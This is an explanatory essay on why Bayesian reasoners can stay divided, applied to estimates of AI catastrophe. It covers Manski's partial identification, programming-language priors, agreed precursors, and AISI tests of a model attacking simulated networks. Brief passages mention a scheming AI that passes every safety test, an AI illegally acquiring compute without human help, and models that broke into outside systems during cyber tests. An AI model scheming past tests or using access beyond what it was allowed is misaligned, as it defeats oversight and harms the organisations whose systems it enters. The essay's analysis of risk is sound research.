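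Other theorems assume that people agree on the likelihoods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, the posterior probabilities of false hypotheses will then very probably approach zero as evidence accumulates. The entry separately treats vague or disputed likelihoods, which can make a large difference.

In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two polling experts estimate the probability that the first of two parties will win an election, and then learn whom each party has nominated. One expert thinks the first party chose its weaker candidate and lowers the estimate from 42% to 33%, while the other thinks it chose its stronger candidate and raises the estimate from 58% to 67%. Both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly to the same news. Opinions move apart in this way exactly when one person's likelihood ratio is below 1 and the other's is above 1, and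 here the ratios are 0.7 and about 1.4.

### Uncertainty that more data cannot remove

People may also be unsure what a piece of evidence means. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) gives the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of such a programme. But if the inspectors found residue everywhere in the country, they would suspect their instruments or the local geology.

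Suppose that after an unlimited number of readings, 70% are positive, and that two people both consider this share four times as probable if there is a weapons programme as if there is not. If they initially thought the probability of a programme was 1% and 50% respectively, they end at about 4% and 80%. Further readings would not change these probabilities, because people can learn only the share of positive results from them, and both already know it.

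Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, in any standard model where opinions would otherwise merge, adding a tiny uncertainty about the signals can leave a large and permanent disagreement. Each person is then nearly sure of learning the truth but may also be nearly sure that the other will not. The result holds when, under the added uncertainty, the probability of surprising frequencies falls off slowly, but not when it falls off as fast as in a normal distribution.

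The two people still come to agree about future signals, but they disagree about the state of the world that produces them. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an extreme case with two possible states, A and B. Observers see an endless series of *a*'s if the state is A and the signal is always right, or if the state is B and the signal is always wrong. Observers would likewise be unable to tell a harmless AI system from a scheming one if both passed every safety test.

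Econometricians call this an identification problem. They distinguish it from sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski 2003), the economist Charles Manski shows what one can still conclude. Let F be the event that a machine has a fault, and R the event that its owner responds to a survey. If nobody knows anything about the owners who don't respond, then

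P(F | R) × P(R) ≤ P(F) ≤ P(F | R) × P(R) + P(not-R)

If 80% of owners respond to a survey and 5% of them report a fault, the share of faulty machines is between 4% and 24%. A higher response rate would narrow this range, but surveying a million owners instead of a thousand would not. An assumption about the missing owners would also narrow it. If their machines are faulty at the same rate as the others, the answer is 5%. Stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". A quantity is *partially identified* when the data and the assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value.

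In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that people can make decisions without choosing one value from the range. He recommends minimising the maximum regret, which is the most one could lose by not making the best choice. Suppose a recall costs $16 per machine and prevents a $100 loss for each faulty one. If 4% of machines are faulty, recalling them all costs $12 more per machine than it saves. If 24% are faulty, not recalling them loses $8 more per machine than a recall would cost. Minimising maximum regret therefore means not recalling them. The cautious rule for sets of priors would favour the recall, because it compares the worst outcomes, which are $16 per machine with a recall and $24 without one.

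### The argument that such probabilities are not canonical

In February 2026, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* applied some of these ideas to AI. The essay calls a probability "canonical" if reasonable scientific frameworks all give it about the same value on the available evidence. The probability of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical, but the author argues that the probability of extinction from AI is not, even for an ideal Bayesian with unlimited computing power.

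The author illustrates this with two imaginary frameworks, loosely based on a real exchange. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared building AGI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answered with a parable about welcoming an approaching asteroid for similar reasons. In the "asteroid" framework, catastrophe is the natural expectation, while in the "surgery" framework it is one risk of a treatment that may be worth having.

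The first part of the argument is that both frameworks predict the same record of no catastrophes, so another year without one barely changes the odds between them.

The author argues that averaging over many theories to cancel out extreme ones still depends on the framework, because the framework also determines the weights in the average. One formal version of Occam's razor treats theories as computer programs and halves the prior for each additional bit of length, but a program's length depends on the programming language. Suppose the high-risk theories are ten bits shorter than the low-risk ones in one language and ten bits longer in another. The prior odds are then 1,024 to 1 in favour of high risk in the first language and 1,024 to 1 against it in the second.

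In this symmetric case, if the high-risk theories give catastrophe a probability h, the low-risk ones give it l, and each language favours its own group by k bits, the overall estimates differ by

(h − l) × (2ᵏ − 1)/(2ᵏ + 1)

With h = 50% and l = 1%, one bit produces a difference of about 16 percentage points, and ten bits produce almost the full 49. The difference has a limit because adding a translator of fixed length converts any program from one language to the other. So the author doesn't conclude that all numbers are equally good.

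People using the two frameworks may draw opposite conclusions from the same event. If a new AI model discovers many unknown security flaws in software, someone with the asteroid framework may conclude that AI is outrunning human control. Someone with the surgery framework may expect the shock to make governments act in time, and so lower their risk estimate. The author models the gap between their estimates as a random walk with steps of equal size. If 45% of observations widen the gap and the rest narrow it, agreement takes about ten times as long as it would if every observation narrowed it. At 49% it takes about fifty times as long, and above 50% the gap tends to grow.

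Some definitions of catastrophe include the "permanent loss of humanity's potential". A simulation that stops after a finite time cannot confirm that a loss is permanent, because humanity might recover later. Any program that sorts simulated futures into catastrophes and non-catastrophes must therefore misclassify some of them. The author proves that reducing these errors requires extra information that neither computation nor data can supply. As a result, people with different frameworks may calculate the probabilities of different events.

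### What is derived and what is assumed

The effect of a likelihood ratio of 1 follows from Bayes' theorem, and the effect of swapping the languages follows from how the prior treats program length. Neither result shows that actual theories about AI have these properties. The author writes only that "perhaps" each theory is simple in its own framework, and concedes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky are not running rival simulations. Nobody has written their views as programs and measured how long a translation would be. The author also admits that Bostrom considers probabilities of doom from 1% to 99% without choosing among them, so the original exchange was more about how to decide than about how probable doom is.

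Manski's work supports the essay only in part. He calculates the endpoints of his ranges from data and stated assumptions, while the essay doesn't calculate a range for AI. He knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, so he could answer the puzzle about programming languages by rejecting the prior based on program length instead of asking which language to use.

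Whether we can learn anything from an uneventful record also depends on the theory. The author says that even a thousand years of safe AI would not wash out the priors. But if a theory gives AI a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the probability of ten safe years under that theory is about 90%, and the probability of a thousand is about 0.004%. The likelihood ratio in favor of a theory on which AI is certainly safe is therefore only 1.1 after ten safe years but about 23,000 after a thousand. The author's claim holds only for theories that predict a long safe period before the catastrophe, such as those on which AI must first reach a certain level of capability.

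Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that observing only a past in which they survived does not bias people's estimates of risk from the historical record. If it did, a safe record would mislead them about the risk.

Opposite readings of an event may also lead to predictions that people can test. In the example of the security flaws, one side expects governments to respond effectively and the other doesn't. A few years later, people can check whether governments passed new rules and whether companies repaired the flaws. If the two frameworks give these developments different probabilities, the likelihood ratio is no longer 1. The disagreement would be untestable only if both frameworks gave the same probabilities to every step before the catastrophe.

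In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves supports the point about definitions. She notes that extinction doesn't cover all the cases that concern existential risk researchers, and examines alternatives based on the loss of value. Cappelen and colleagues' figures for destruction likewise covered more than extinction. But a forecaster can avoid the problem of permanence by choosing an event with a deadline, such as human extinction by 2100.

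Permanence doesn't always prevent us from calculating a probability, either. A gambler who starts with $1 and bets $1 each round, with a 60% chance of winning each bet, has exactly a one-third chance of never going broke. No finite number of rounds could confirm that she never will, but we can calculate the probability because we know how the game works. The author's argument concerns models of the future that are too complicated for such a calculation, so the difficulty comes as much from their complexity as from permanence.

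### A planet that has never seen a meteor

A different objection is that people can sometimes predict an unprecedented catastrophe very well. Suppose the inhabitants of an Earth-like planet that no meteor has ever hit see one the size of the Moon heading straight for them. It would be absurd for them to call the probability of extinction unknowable just because they have no record of earlier impacts.

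The inhabitants could predict the catastrophe with a rough calculation. At 20 kilometres per second, an object with the Moon's mass carries about 1.5 × 10³¹ joules of energy. Boiling away all the Earth's oceans would take about 4 × 10²⁷ joules, so the impact would release thousands of times the energy needed. The inhabitants can test the laws behind this calculation by dropping stones and boiling water. Norton could accept their prediction, because well-tested facts about motion and heat warrant it.

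This objection refutes the view that a probability requires a record of the same kind of event, but that isn't the view in the essay, which uses asteroids as an example of a canonical probability. The reply is that everyone agrees about the mechanism of an impact, while the dispute about AI is over the mechanism itself. More observations of an asteroid improve everyone's estimate of its path, but more observations of AI may fit both sides' theories.

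An ideal reasoner might also be able to decide between the theories of AI using only what people already know about algorithms, economics and politics. The reply is correct that even a large amount of evidence is useless if it fits both theories equally well. This explains why people who disagree about AI have not yet converged, but it doesn't show that they can't. Disputes about mechanisms can be settled without a catastrophe, as when experiments settled whether large neural networks usually just memorise their training examples.

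### What repeated tests can establish

Some quantities connected with AI are as easy to estimate as the bias of a coin. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes AISI's tests of a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI, quoted in Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 in a later AISI test.

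AISI can run the same model on the same network repeatedly, and the results vary from run to run. This is close to a deliberately built chance setup, so Norton and the Bayesians can both accept a probability of success. The prior matters little. For the earlier version, a uniform prior gives a 33% probability of success on the next attempt, and the Jeffreys prior gives 32%. A stronger prior has more influence, but a long enough record would outweigh it. Suppose one person's prior is equivalent to ten imaginary attempts with one success, and another's to ten with five. After 3 successes in 10 real attempts, they expect success rates of 20% and 40%. After 300 in 1,000, they would both expect about 30%.

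Ten attempts per version leave a lot of uncertainty. The usual 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for the earlier version and from 26% to 88% for the newer one. If both versions had the same success rate and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded overall, the newer version would get six or more of those successes about 18% of the time. The improvement is plausible, but these 20 attempts alone don't establish it. AISI also reports that the newer version completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

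More runs could make the success rate as precise as anyone wanted, but getting from there to a probability of catastrophe requires further premises:

- Real targets are about as easy to attack as the simulated networks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the simulations had no active defenders or security monitoring.
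- The attacker can get into the network in the first place. AISI's simulations begin after this step.
- Somebody directs a model to attack, or a model does so on its own. In a statement quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, AISI says that it explicitly directed the model and gave it network access.
- We know how many attacks there will be and how far their outcomes depend on one another. A single software repair might stop all of them, and a single unknown flaw might let all of them succeed.
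- Taking over networks leads to a catastrophe, and not just to losses for the organisations that own them.
- Nobody contains the damage in time.
- The success rate stays about the same as both models and defences change.

Suppose four of the conditions in such a chain each have a probability between one in 10 and one in 1,000, given the ones before. Their product then lies between one in 10,000 and one in a trillion. Raising the test success rate from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 only doubles the final estimate, while the uncertainty about the other conditions can change it by a factor of up to 100 million. The tests are useful because they replace one guess with a measurement and could show that a future model is much less capable than people feared.

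### Agreeing on precursors in advance

As a remedy, the essay proposes that people with rival frameworks agree on a precursor, an observable event that must come before the catastrophe, and decide beforehand whether it should raise or lower their estimates. For AI, the essay's example is a system that acquires $100 million worth of computing resources illegally and without human help. For pandemics, it is sustained person-to-person transmission.

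If the catastrophe, D, really can't happen without the precursor, C, then

P(D) = P(C) × P(D | C)

The probability of the catastrophe given the precursor, P(D | C), may be anything from 0 to 1, so P(D) lies between 0 and P(C). This is another of Manski's ranges, with the unknown P(D | C) in place of the missing survey answers. If people could agree that the precursor has at most a 5% chance of occurring in the next decade, they would also have to agree that the catastrophe has at most a 5% chance, but they would still have no lower limit above zero. The upper limit would fail too if an AI system could cause the catastrophe without the precursor or could hide the precursor.

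Years without a precursor can also be evidence about the risk. Suppose everyone agrees that the precursor has a 20% chance of occurring each year if a high-risk theory is true and a 2% chance if it is false. After ten years without it, someone who initially gave the theory a 50% probability would lower that to about 12%, and someone who gave it 1% would lower that to about 0.13%. If the precursor occurred in the first year instead, their probabilities would rise to about 91% and 9%.

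Agreeing only on the direction of the change is not enough. Suppose both people agree that the precursor is evidence for the high-risk theory, but the first considers it 1.1 times as probable under that theory and the second considers it ten times as probable. The first person's probability for the theory rises from 1% to 1.1%, and the second's rises from 50% to 91%. They need to agree roughly on the likelihood ratio. They should also agree on separate predictions for the event and for the response to it, since an alarming event may reveal a danger and also persuade governments to reduce it.

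Choosing the precursor is difficult in practice. An event very close to the catastrophe would be strong evidence, but it might come too late. A minor security failure would occur more often, but people would disagree more about its relevance to extinction. Analysts understand much of the path from a minor reactor fault to core damage, but people disagree about the path from a minor AI failure to extinction.

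In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cyber tests. Such incidents may not bring people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe closer together, because someone with a high estimate can treat them as evidence that developers can't control their models, while someone with a low estimate can stress that the companies found the problem and that no catastrophe followed. The disclosures alone don't show that anyone's estimate changed. To find out whether opinions converged, researchers would need estimates from the same people before and after the disclosures, using the same definition of catastrophe.

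Even people who interpreted the incidents the same way might have moved apart at first. If both thought the incidents were three times as probable under the high-risk theory as under the alternative, someone who gave that theory 1% would move to about 3%, and someone who gave it 50% would move to 75%. The gap between them would widen from 49 to 72 percentage points. So a wider gap after an incident wouldn't show that people disagree about how to interpret it. To find that out, a survey would also have to ask them how probable they thought the incident was under each theory, preferably before it happened.
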